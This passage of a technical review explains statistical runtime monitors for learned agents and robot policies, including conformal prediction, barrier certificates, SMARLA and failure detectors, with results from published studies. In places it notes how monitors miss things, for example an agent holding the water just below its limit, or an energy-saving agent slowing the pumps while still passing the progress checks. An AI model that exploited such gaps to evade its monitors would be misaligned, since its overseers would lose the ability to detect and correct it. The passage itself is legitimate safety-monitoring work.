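Margins can also help estimate how often violations happen, even before there are enough to count. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. One of its main results concerns readings that pass a high threshold. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which they pass it, called the *excess*, approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

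P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of the excess, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. Very large excesses are relatively common if ξ is positive, while the excess has a maximum if ξ is negative. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ).

Suppose the operators count a near miss whenever the water comes within 1 degree of its limit, so a violation is a near miss with an excess of more than 1 degree. On the healthy plant, near misses occur on 1 step in 100, with an average excess of 0.217 degrees and ξ = 0. The share of near misses that are violations is exp(−1/0.217), or 1%, which gives the plant's usual violation rate of 1 in 10,000 steps. If a fault doubles the average excess, the share rises to 10% and the rate to 1 in 1,000. In a 30-day month, a healthy plant averages about 86 near misses and less than one violation.

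The main source of uncertainty is ξ. With 86 near misses, its standard error is about 0.1, so values from −0.2 to 0.2 are all plausible. For the same average excess, ξ = 0.2 gives a violation rate of 1 in 4,600 and ξ = −0.2 gives 1 in 147,000. A month of near-miss data therefore places the rate within a factor of about 30, which is still more precise than an estimate based only on the absence of violations that month.

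Traffic engineers use the method because crashes at any one junction are rare. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, applied it to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. Their margin was the time between one vehicle leaving the point where two paths cross and the next vehicle reaching it. They estimated how many crashes to expect from these times alone. At 7 of 12 junctions, the estimate fell within the confidence interval calculated from historical crashes. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, since intervals based on a few crashes are wide. The estimates were also very uncertain because the observation periods were short.

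The method assumes that near misses and violations have the same causes and differ only in severity. It also assumes that conditions stay the same and that the near misses are independent. Operators can make them more nearly independent by keeping only the worst reading from each warm spell.

A learning agent can undermine the first assumption. An agent that screens its own actions, like the one Luo and colleagues built, may save energy by holding the water just below the limit for hours. That produces many near misses, but they provide little information about the prediction errors that cause most of its violations.

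### Forecasting the margin

An operator who wants to prevent a violation today needs a forecast of today's margin, with some allowance for error. *Conformal prediction* is a way to set that allowance without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to robustness values. Their basic method has four steps:

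1. Forecast the robustness value on each of K *calibration runs*, which the forecasting model has not seen in training, and record the forecast minus the true value. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. On a new run, subtract that error from the forecast.
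4. Raise an alarm if the result is negative.

Suppose each run at the plant lasts one day, and each morning a model forecasts that day's smallest margin. With 99 calibration days and δ = 0.05, p is 95, so the allowance is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 degrees, a forecast of 1.2 degrees leaves 0.4 after subtracting the allowance, and there is no alarm. A forecast of 0.6 degrees leaves −0.2, so the alarm sounds even though the model forecasts no violation.

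The method works because, if the new day is like the calibration days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 95 is therefore 95%. This holds however inaccurate the forecasting model is, but a bad model has large errors, which increase the allowance and make false alarms more frequent. At least 19 calibration runs are necessary for 95%, because with fewer the formula gives a rank beyond that of the largest recorded error.

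### What the 95% covers

The guarantee limits how often a day has a violation with no alarm before it. With δ = 0.05, this happens on at most 5% of days. The guarantee doesn't mean the monitor catches 95% of violations. The healthy plant has a violation on only about 2.8% of days, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet the guarantee.

To be sure of missing no more than a tenth of those days, the operators would have to set δ at 0.28%. That requires about a year of calibration days, and the allowance would then be the largest error of that year, which would probably cause many false alarms. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to systems with fairly frequent violations than to a well-run plant.

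The 95% is also an average over all the sets of calibration days the operators might have collected. With 99 days, the true figure for any particular set will usually be between 91% and 98%. The guarantee applies only to a single forecast made at a fixed time. If the operators repeat the forecast every five minutes, each forecast has a 5% chance of an excessive error, and the chance of at least one such error in a day is higher than 5%.

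Lindemann and colleagues also describe a second method, which sets a separate allowance for the predicted state at each future step and then takes the worst case. This shows which part of a rule is in danger and when. To keep the total risk at δ over H steps, the method gives each step a risk of δ/H, so it needs much more data. With δ = 0.05 and 200 steps, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs to get any finite allowance.

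### Tests on a simulated aircraft and car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods in a simulator of the F-16 fighter. The rule was that the aircraft must not drop below 750 metres in the next two seconds. They trained a neural network on 1,520 flights to predict altitude, calibrated it on 5,680 more and tested it on 100. With the basic method and δ = 0.05, the error was within the allowance on 96 of the 100 flights, and none of the flights that the monitor classified as safe broke the rule. The second method also classified no unsafe flights as safe, but its estimates were more cautious.

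They then tested the basic method on a simulated car in a long left turn, using two different learned controllers and only 200 calibration runs for each. One rule limited how far the car could stray from the centre of its lane. The other required it to return promptly after a smaller deviation and stay there for five seconds. Across the four combinations of controller and rule, the error was within the allowance on 92 to 98 of 100 test runs. A method that was right 95% of the time would score 92 or lower about one time in eight, so the 92 is no cause for concern.

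The monitor missed between zero and two unsafe runs per hundred in the car tests. These counts don't measure false alarms, because a run with an alarm counts as a success whether or not the car later broke the rule.

### When conditions change

The symmetry behind conformal prediction fails if the new day is unlike the calibration days. For example, a plant calibrated in spring will still be running in summer, and a new version of the policy may run the plant differently. Three later papers try to handle this kind of *distribution shift*.

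*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the engineers know an upper bound, ε, on the size of the shift. The shift can be measured by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. The monitor then uses 1 − δ + ε in place of 1 − δ. For the plant with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the allowance would be the 98th smallest of the 99 errors. If ε reached 0.05, the formula would require a 100th error, which doesn't exist, and collecting more data wouldn't help as long as ε was at least as large as the acceptable risk, δ.

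In one test, they added random noise to an F-16's altitude and then increased the noise by a sixth. The ordinary method missed the target of 80% of errors within the allowance, while the robust one met it with ε = 0.142. But they had estimated ε from 1,000 runs under each set of conditions, which an operator facing a new kind of weather would not have. In a later paper on drone swarms, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, the same team (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes that ε is often not exactly known and acts as a parameter for making the monitor more cautious. If ε is guessed, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the guess.

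Lin and colleagues need no such bound. They use *adaptive* conformal prediction, which adjusts the allowance as results come in:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded its allowance (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a success), and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With the paper's values, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.0005. In the long run, the share of misses approaches 10% no matter how conditions change.

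This guarantee covers only the long-run average. After T steps, the share of misses can still differ from 10% by up to 181/T. At the plant, it would take 63 days to bring that limit down to one percentage point. The misses could also all fall on hot afternoons, when they matter most, as long as the monitor was right the rest of the time.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated cars driven by reinforcement learning agents. They disturbed the first, a small car in a corridor, by removing 5 of the 21 beams of its distance sensor or by adding noise. The second, a racing car, had trained with one other car on the track and was tested with up to five. The monitor forecast collisions up to five steps ahead. In the table, *recall* is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that were correct.

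| Allowance for error | Recall, missing beams | Precision, missing beams | Recall, five other cars | Precision, five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Robust conformal | 45% | 87% | 77% | 71% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

When beams were missing, the adaptive method on its own predicted no more collisions than the ordinary method, even though its long-run guarantee held. The large improvement came from retraining the forecasting model on the cases it had got most wrong. In the corridor, that meant learning from crashes under the new conditions, and crashes are free in a simulator but very expensive elsewhere. The robust method's low recall is odd, because with the same calibration data its allowance should never be smaller than the ordinary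 method's. The shifts were larger than the robust method permits, but that alone doesn't explain the result. Its scores also varied widely between the ten trials.

### Barrier functions

A margin can be large even when an accident is already certain. The car in the emergency braking example still has a distance margin of 30 metres when nothing can prevent the collision. A better measure would account for speed as well as distance.

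A *barrier function* B does this by assigning a danger score to every state of the system. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, require three things of it:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its value now.

If all three hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's starting value. As with the gambler who bets on the violation log, this is because the average score can't rise and every run that becomes unsafe ends with a score of at least 1. A system that starts at B = 0.1 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever becoming unsafe, so B is a *certificate* of its safety.

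The plant's temperature limit is unsuitable for such a barrier because even a healthy plant eventually exceeds it, so B would have to be at least 1 from the start. Looser conditions exist for guarantees over a limited time, and Cao and colleagues say their method extends to them. The minimum water flow that stops a chiller's tubes from freezing is a better candidate, since a healthy plant should never go below it.

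Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a barrier is valid. For complicated systems, they often train a neural network on examples to act as B, and the third condition may then fail in states the examples did not cover. It may also fail later, when the machine wears or its surroundings change.

### Testing a barrier in service

Cao and colleagues test the third condition while the system runs. Their monitor is an e-process, the kind of betting balance that can also track violations. The balance starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

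1 + λ × (rise in B)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the step. If B falls, the rise is negative and the balance shrinks. As long as the barrier is valid, B doesn't rise on average, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The alarm sounds when the balance reaches 1/α, and the chance that this ever happens during a run with a valid barrier is at most α.

The balance must never become negative, which limits λ. If B can fall by at most d in one step, λ can be at most 1/d. Since B is never negative, it can't fall by more than its current value, so λ = 1/B is always safe. Cao and colleagues use 1/B as the upper limit, and their monitor bets more when B has been rising steadily and nothing when B has recently trended downward.

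Suppose a barrier B for the chiller's flow is 0.1 at normal flow and 1 at the minimum, and the pumps can lower it by at most 0.2 in one step. A constant λ of 5 is then safe. If the flow starts to drop and B rises by 0.05 per step, each step multiplies the balance by 1.25. With α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the balance reaches 20. The balance is 18.2 after 13 steps and 22.7 after 14, so the alarm sounds after 70 minutes. B is then 0.8, and the operators have 20 minutes before the flow reaches its minimum.

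Without the assumption about the pumps, the alarm would come too late. Under the limit λ ≤ 1/B, the balance can grow by at most the same factor as B during a steady rise. B grows by a factor of 10 between 0.1 and 1, so the balance could not reach 20 before the flow fell to its minimum. This makes sense because a barrier that starts at 0.1 allows a 10% chance of an accident, so one accident isn't enough evidence to reject it at the 5% level. A useful monitor needs either a barrier that starts very low or some knowledge of how quickly the system can change.

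The guarantee also applies to one run at a time, because the balance resets to 1 at the start of each run. If the plant's operators treated every day as a run, α = 0.05 would allow up to 18 false alarms a year. To get no more than one a year, they would need a threshold of 365.

### Results on a robot arm

Cao and colleagues first tested the monitor for false alarms on a simple system with a barrier they had proved valid. They ran the system 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting points, with α = 0.05. At the worst starting point, the monitor raised a false alarm on only 0.9% of runs.

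The more practical test used a simulated robot arm. Its policy was π0.5, a pre-trained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The paper does not present π0.5 as a reinforcement learning agent, but the monitor works the same way for any fixed policy. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack, and it counted as unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace. For each task, Cao and colleagues trained a barrier on 20 normal runs. They then introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force.

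Without intervention, the arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm triggered an immediate stop, it left in 19. For this result, the alarm threshold was lower early in each run, starting at about 3.7 and rising to 10. The lower threshold weakens the guarantee, so the false alarm probability could be as high as 27% instead of the nominal 10%. With a constant threshold of 10, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

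The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without a fault, but 30 runs is a small sample. A monitor that raised false alarms on 9% of such runs would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in 30.

In the fastest failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. When an alarm did come first, the median lead time was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, which is ample for an automatic stop but too short for a human operator to react.

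Cao and colleagues caution that an alarm is evidence against the barrier's condition, not a prediction that the system will become unsafe. In another test, they disturbed a mathematical model of an oscillator so that its barrier was no longer valid. The monitor correctly raised an alarm on 47% of a million runs, but none of those runs left the safe region.

An accident can also happen when no alarm is due. If a barrier allows a 10% chance of an accident, some systems will have one while behaving as the barrier permits. An operator who needs to know whether the flow is about to reach its minimum should therefore also watch the flow margin.

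### Limits without a useful margin

Some constraints have no natural margin. A safety door is either locked or unlocked, and a maintenance log either has the required signature or doesn't. Engineers can always invent a number, such as the time since someone last checked the lock, but it may not reflect how close the system is to a violation.

In the school-bus violations by Waymo's cars, a monitor could measure a waiting car's distance to the point where it would illegally pass the bus, but that distance alone would not give a useful warning. A car that has correctly stopped and one that is about to drive on may both be only a few metres from that point. They differ in the software's decision about whether the bus is loading children, so the monitor would have to examine that decision.

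Sudden failures are another problem. If a pump's shaft snaps, the flow can drop from normal to nothing in seconds, well within one five-minute step, so the margin can be well above zero at one reading and negative at the next. More frequent readings help if something can act on them in time, but the margin shows no trend before the failure for a statistical test to detect. Such failures call for a cut-off that acts directly on the flow, or a measurement that changes earlier, such as the vibration of the shaft.

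A sensor error makes the measured margin wrong. If the thermometer reads 1 degree too low, water at 8.5 degrees appears to be at 7.5, and the plant records a margin of half a degree while breaking its 8-degree limit. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the monitor has the exact positions of the car and its obstacles.

Conformal prediction would probably not reveal the faulty thermometer either. The model forecasts from the thermometer's past readings, and the operators check the forecasts against its later readings. Once the thermometer's error is steady, the forecast margin and the measured margin are both 1 degree too high, so the difference between them looks normal.

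## Predicting violations from the agent's behaviour

When a limit has no useful margin, or the margin shrinks too late, a monitor can look for warning signs in the agent's behaviour. Engineers train such a monitor on past runs, each labelled safe or unsafe. It can work very well in simulations where violations are common, but violations are rare on a well-run plant, so the monitor has few examples to learn from and most of its alarms are false.

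### How SMARLA turns reward estimates into alarms

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, describe a monitor for agents trained by Q-learning. For each action it could take now, such an agent estimates the total reward it can expect from then on. These estimates are its *Q-values*, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. SMARLA needs only the Q-values, so it works in the same way for any kind of sensor. Engineers build and run it in five steps:

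1. Run the agent from many starting points. Label an episode unsafe if it contains a violation and safe if it doesn't.
2. Sort the states into groups. Divide every Q-value by a fixed number d and round up. Two states belong to the same group if the results match for every action.
3. Describe each episode by a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each group that the agent visited.
4. Train a *random forest* to predict the label from the row. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the episodes.
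5. In service, update the row at every step and average the trees' predictions. The result is an estimated probability that the current episode will become unsafe.

Suppose the hypothetical plant's agent chooses between fast and slow pumping, and d is 5. A state with Q-values of 412 and 407 gives 83 and 82 after dividing by d and rounding up. A state with 414 and 409 gives the same pair, so the two states share a group. A state with 416 and 409 gives 84 and 82, so it belongs to a different group even though its Q-values are nearly identical to those of the second state.

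The grouping makes the learning problem much smaller. In one of the paper's tasks, it reduced 424,962 distinct states to 1,659 groups. But the row of ones and zeros doesn't record the order of the visits or how often the agent returned to a group.

The designers can choose between three alarm rules, all based on a confidence interval around the forest's estimate:

mean ± 1.96 σ/√m

where σ is the standard deviation of the trees' predictions and m is the number of trees. The most cautious rule raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%, another when the mean does, and the least cautious when the lower end does.

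The interval measures only how precisely m trees determine the forest's average, and the designers choose m. It therefore doesn't support Zolfagharian and colleagues' interpretation of the upper end as a value that the true probability has a 97.5% chance of being below. If 100 trees have a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the upper end is 50.9% and the cautious rule raises an alarm. With 400 trees and the same mean and spread, the upper end is 47.9% and the rule raises no alarm, although the evidence about the plant is the same. The three rules are best thought of as three settings of the alarm's sensitivity.

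### Results on three simulated tasks

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on 1,000 new episodes of each of three standard tasks. In *cart-pole*, a pole-balancing task, a violation occurs if the cart leaves its track. In *mountain car*, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb the hill on its right and must not cross the border on its left. In the highway task, the agent drives fast on a three-lane road and must not hit another car. The results below are for the most cautious rule.

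| Task | Unsafe episodes in training | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 215 of 2,200 | 99 of 99 | 11 of 901 | 104 steps |
| Mountain car | 279 of 2,200 | 132 of 132 | 2 of 868 | 74 steps |
| Highway | 222 of 4,000 | 40 of 59 | 46 of 941 | 3 steps |

The other rules raise fewer false alarms but give less warning time. On cart-pole, moving from the upper to the lower end of the interval removed all 11 false alarms and shortened the average warning from 104 steps to 83. On the highway, the same change reduced false alarms only from 46 to 38.

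The highway result is much weaker than the paper's headline figures suggest. The reported recall of 96.6% is an average weighted by the number of safe and unsafe episodes, and 94% of the episodes were safe, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 94.1%. SMARLA predicted 68% of the collisions. It made 65 mistakes (19 missed collisions and 46 false alarms), while one that never raised an alarm would have made 59. SMARLA is still the better of the two because missing a collision is usually far worse than a false alarm, but not by much if three steps are too few to avoid the crash.

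The forest may score perfectly on the other two tasks, cart-pole and mountain car, because the starting position decides whether an episode will end in a violation, and the forest was trained on hundreds of similar starts. The starting position decides the outcome because the physics in the standard versions of these tasks has no randomness, and SMARLA assumes an agent that always takes the same action in the same state. On the highway, the agent can see other cars only within a certain range, so a collision may depend on a car that was not yet visible when the forest made its prediction.

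### Predicting hard conditions instead of bad behaviour

A monitor can also score well without using any information about the agent's behaviour. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) shows this for coding agents, which are language models that fix faults in software. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and half the problems are hard. A predictor based only on whether the problem is hard will rate a random failure as more likely to fail than a random success 90% of the time, counting ties as half. The paper finds that real agents and predictors largely follow this pattern.

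Hot weather could have the same effect at the cooling plant. Suppose the healthy plant has violations only on hot afternoons, there are about fifteen such afternoons a year, and about half of them have a violation. An alarm on every hot afternoon would then catch every violation, with about one false alarm for each true one. A weather forecast would do as well as the monitor, and both would fail after a fault that made the water too warm on cool days.

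Operators can check for this by comparing the monitor's scores on hot afternoons that end in a violation with its scores on hot afternoons that don't. If the scores are no higher before violations, the monitor has only learned to track the weather.

### Why reward estimates can predict violations

Q-values estimate future reward rather than constraint violations, but they predict violations in SMARLA's three tasks because each violation also reduces the agent's reward. When the cart leaves its track, the episode ends and the agent loses the point it would have earned at every remaining step. The penalty is 200 points for crossing the left border in mountain car and 10 points, before the rewards are rescaled, for a collision on the highway. A well-trained agent's Q-values should therefore fall as it approaches a violation.

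The forest can learn any pattern that comes before violations, including a rise in Q-values rather than a fall. If a fault lets the plant's water run warm and the agent therefore predicts larger energy savings, unusually high Q-values could become the warning sign. But the forest can learn this pattern only from episodes in which it occurred.

The method fails when safe and dangerous states have the same Q-values, because it then puts them in the same group. An agent rewarded only for saving energy will assign the same Q-values to an idle cooling tower whether or not the standing water contains *Legionella*.

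Q-values are also only as accurate as the agent's knowledge. An agent that correctly expects a costly collision will usually steer away from it. The remaining collisions are ones it could no longer avoid or didn't expect, and its Q-values may look normal until the end if it didn't expect the collision. This could explain some of the 19 missed collisions. Q-values can also look normal when a machine wears, because they still describe the machine the agent trained on.

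SMARLA also ignores any group of states that did not occur in its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent in such cases, but decided against it because the test episodes contained few new groups. In a plant, unfamiliar states may be the most dangerous, so SMARLA would need a separate detector for them.

SMARLA also requires a limited list of possible actions. An agent that can set a pump to any speed would need the range of speeds divided into fixed steps.

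### When nearly every alarm is false

Between 6% and 13% of the episodes in SMARLA's tests were unsafe. In the highway test, 40 of the 86 alarms were true, which seems acceptable, but the proportion would be much lower for an agent that rarely collided.

Suppose only one episode in 10,000 is unsafe and the monitor's error rates stay the same. It still detects 68% of collisions and raises a false alarm in 4.9% of safe episodes. In 10,000 episodes, it would raise about 489 false alarms and on average 0.68 true ones. Only about one alarm in 720 would be true. In general, the share of true alarms is

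rπ / ( rπ + f(1 − π) )

where π is the share of episodes that are unsafe, r is the share of those that the monitor detects, and f is the false alarm rate in safe episodes.

The near-perfect result on cart-pole leads to the same problem. With 11 false alarms in 901 safe episodes, about one alarm in 120 would be true. The least cautious rule had no false alarms, but 901 episodes are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1 in 300, which would still produce 33 false alarms for every violation.

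The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 15,000, with no loss of detection, for half the highway alarms to be true. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 44,000 safe episodes with no false alarms.

The forest's probabilities are misleading for the same reason. They apply when unsafe episodes are about as common as in the training data, where they made up 5.6% of highway episodes. If the true share is 1 in 10,000 and nothing else differs, a score of 50% corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 590.

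The hypothetical plant is an easier case, because about ten days a year contain a violation. If a monitor made one prediction a day with the highway error rates, it would raise about 7 true alarms and 17 false ones a year. If the violation were a chiller bursting, and this happened on one day in 10,000, the monitor would still raise about 18 false alarms a year, but only one true alarm every 40 years.

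An alarm that is almost always false can still be useful. If handing the plant to its old controller prevents the violation, the handover is worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 720 whenever the damage would cost more than 720 times as much as the handover. A day of slightly higher electricity use is a small loss compared with months without a chiller. In a car, however, braking hard on a motorway 720 times to prevent one collision could cause others.

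### Making violations more common in simulation

An engineer who needs more examples of rare violations can simulate them. *Importance sampling* makes the causes of violations more common in the simulator than in reality, then corrects for the difference. For example, if a thermometer fault happens on one day in 1,000 but the engineer simulates it on half of all days, each violation on a day with the fault counts as 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, of a violation.

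The correction becomes unreliable in long simulations because it multiplies together one factor for every random event. Suppose a sensor has a small chance of an error at each of 40 steps, and the engineer raises that chance to 50%. A realistic failure might involve one or two errors, but fewer than one simulated run in a billion would have that few. Nearly all the simulated failures would have about 20 errors, and the correction would give them almost no weight. The estimate would then be far too low.

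*Splitting* avoids changing the probabilities. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, used it on a simulated self-driving car changing lanes. The car had a conventional controller, but the method treats the controller as a black box and would work equally well with a learned policy. It uses the robustness value of each traffic rule as a measure of how close a run came to a violation:

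1. Simulate 250 runs.
2. Discard the 25 that stayed furthest from a violation, and set a threshold at the edge of the remaining group.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a surviving one, up to the moment when that run crossed the threshold. Simulate the rest of it again with new random errors.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the point of violation.

Each round keeps 90% of the runs, so it multiplies the estimated probability by 0.9. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 87 rounds and 2,200 partial runs. Ordinary simulation needs an average of 10,000 full runs to produce one such violation.

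The table gives the estimated number of violations per 10,000 runs for four traffic rules. The reference values come from 100,000 ordinary simulations.

| Rule | Reference | 250 ordinary runs | Learned importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 91 | 120 | 0.07 | 88 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 36 | 0 | Almost 0 | 47 |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 20 | 0 | Almost 0 | 15 |
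| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Splitting gave good estimates for three rules, but its estimate for the rarest rule was about seven times too high. Across five repetitions, the standard deviation for that rule was five times the estimate. The comparison with ordinary simulation is also too favourable to splitting, which needs about 1,500 partial runs on top of its first 250 to reach a probability of 1 in 500. The importance sampling results are more worrying, because the method is meant for rare events but missed violations that happened in about one run in 280.

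Splitting also produces violating runs that could be used to train a monitor. But many of them are copies of the same few runs until late in the run, so 250 of them contain much less information than 250 separate violations.

### Learning from weaker agents

Examples of failures can also come from agents that fail more often. Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict failures using data from earlier, weaker versions of an agent, then used it to choose the situations in which to test the final version. On their two simulated tasks, finding failures this way took 198 and 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. Because this method deliberately selects difficult situations, they used importance sampling to correct the estimated failure rate.

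This works only if the final agent fails in the same kinds of situations as the weaker ones. Suppose early versions of the plant's agent overheat the water because they react too slowly to hot weather, while the final version overheats it only when two pumps restart at once. A model trained on the early versions would direct all the testing to hot days. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore plan to take unsafe episodes from the later stages of training, when the agent behaves more like its final version.

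Simulators introduce a similar risk. Innes and Ramamoorthy assume that their simulator matches reality, but the other cars in it follow fixed paths and all the randomness comes from errors in the car's perception. If the plant's simulator has no dirt in its heat exchangers, the monitor's training data won't include the violations that dirt causes. The monitor may even learn to recognise quirks of the simulator.

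The operators should therefore keep the plant's few real violations out of the training data and use them to test the monitor. The test will be rough, because a monitor that predicts 7 out of 10 real violations could have a true detection rate between about 35% and 93%.

### Spreading a late label over the steps before it

Sometimes the operators know that a run was unsafe but not when it became so. For example, a hospital ward might report in the evening that it had been too warm that day, which gives one label for 288 steps. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, describe a way to divide such a label among the steps. Their network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors to estimate the probability that no violation has happened so far:

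P(no violation by step T) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_T

Training adjusts the factors until their product for each run matches that run's label. The cost of a step with factor f is then −ln f. If a run of four steps has the factors 1, 0.98, 0.2 and 0.95, the probability of no violation is about 19%. The costs are 0, 0.02, 1.61 and 0.05, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the total cost.

Because no factor can exceed 1, the estimated probability can never rise again once it falls. This suits a question such as "has the ward been too warm at any time today?", where a yes can't later become a no, but not "is the ward too warm now?"

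Low and colleagues use these costs to train safer agents. In eight simulated tasks, the agents had to keep their total cost to 25 or less without being told the cost or the limit. Agents trained with TraCeS kept their average cost within the limit on all eight tasks, while agents trained with a simpler network in its place did so on three. The TraCeS agents often earned less reward than agents trained with the true cost. In a small test with human labels, a person marked whether a simulated runner fell in each of 100 runs, and TraCeS again produced safer behaviour than the alternatives.

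These results don't show that TraCeS can give a warning. Its costs tend to peak around the moment when the total crosses the limit, which helps in finding out what went wrong but is too late to prevent it. It also needed about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs for each of the eight tasks. At one label a day, the plant would take more than seven years to collect 2,700 labels, and fewer than 80 of them would come from days with a violation.

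### Monitors built on learned Markov models

SMARLA learns to predict violations directly from the agent's behaviour. The alternative is to learn how the system moves from state to state and calculate the risk from that. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *hidden Markov model*, in which the system moves between states with fixed probabilities and the monitor receives only noisy observations of them. The monitor uses the observations so far to work out which states the system may be in and how likely each is to lead to a violation within a set number of steps.

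Their version gives each probability as a range instead of a single number. Suppose the range for moving from one state to another starts at 1% to 99%, and the designers give this starting range the same weight as 10 observations. If the system then makes the move on 1 of 10 visits, the range narrows to between 5.5% and 54.5%. After 9 moves in 90 visits, the range is 9.1% to 18.9%. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with all the ranges, so its estimates are cautious for states the system has rarely visited.

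This caution helps with rare violations. Skurka and colleagues built one example with states that the system almost never reached. In that example, a model with single probabilities sometimes gave a low risk for very dangerous situations because it had learned from only a handful of visits. The model with ranges overestimated the risk instead.

They also compared the Markov monitor with two monitors that learn directly from data, using simulations of an aircraft landing near ground vehicles, two robots avoiding each other, and a game of snakes and ladders. Given the same amount of data, the Markov monitor missed fewer dangerous situations than the other two, and it didn't raise many more false alarms than an ideal monitor with perfect knowledge of the system. The comparison was somewhat unfair to one of those two, a neural network designed for systems without randomness.

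The main obstacle is that designers must list the possible states and moves between them in advance. When Skurka and colleagues left out some relevant variables, the estimates became less accurate, and in snakes and ladders the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. On the two largest models, with 10,760 and 21,520 states, all the methods gave estimates far from the ideal. The researchers suggest that learning may have stopped too early and that violations were much rarer in those models.

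A plant with 50 sensors has about 10¹⁵ states even if each sensor can only read "high" or "low". An engineer could instead describe it by 20 bands of water temperature, 10 of cooling load and 10 of pump speed. That gives a manageable 2,000 states, but the monitor would get no information from the other sensors.

### Failure detectors for robots

Much current work on predicting failures is on robots that handle objects, controlled by policies that turn camera images into movements. Many of these policies learn by imitating people rather than from reward, but a monitor works the same way in either case.

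Some detectors need no examples of failure, which are scarce. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one called Sentinel, which runs two checks. The first, STAC, compares the robot's successive plans, which overlap in time, and flags inconsistencies. The second uses a separate model that interprets images to check whether the task is progressing, so it can catch a robot whose plans are consistent but whose task has stalled. Neither tests for broken safety limits, though. If a plant agent's task is to save energy, it could pass both checks while steadily slowing the pumps, because it would seem to be making good progress.

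FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is also uncertain. Requiring both signs prevents false alarms when the robot handles something new well, and FIPER still predicted 91% of failures. A variant that reacts to either sign gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The paper recommends this variant where a failure could hurt someone or break something expensive.

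Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, also predict what the robot's next movements will lead to. They first train a detector to estimate from camera images how close a run is to failure. Its training target stays at 0 during a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one, so nobody has to label the moment when a run went wrong. A second network takes the current situation and the planned movements and predicts the detector's internal description of the scene after those movements. ReAP raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold, which Liu and colleagues set from successful runs.

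The score used to compare detectors rewards early alarms on failed runs and no alarms on successful ones. A detector that raised an alarm at the start of every failed run and never on a successful one would score 1. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.5, as would one that raised it at the start of every run. The table gives the scores for four robot policies in simulation. RND measures how unfamiliar the observations are, and the two versions of SAFE use the policy's internal signals.

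| Detector | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | – | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.487 |
| RND | 0.584 | 0.751 | 0.667 | 0.537 |
| FIPER | 0.559 | 0.683 | 0.645 | 0.541 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.622 | 0.758 | 0.589 | 0.551 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.502 | 0.724 | 0.562 | 0.578 |
| ReAP | 0.701 | 0.780 | 0.701 | 0.651 |

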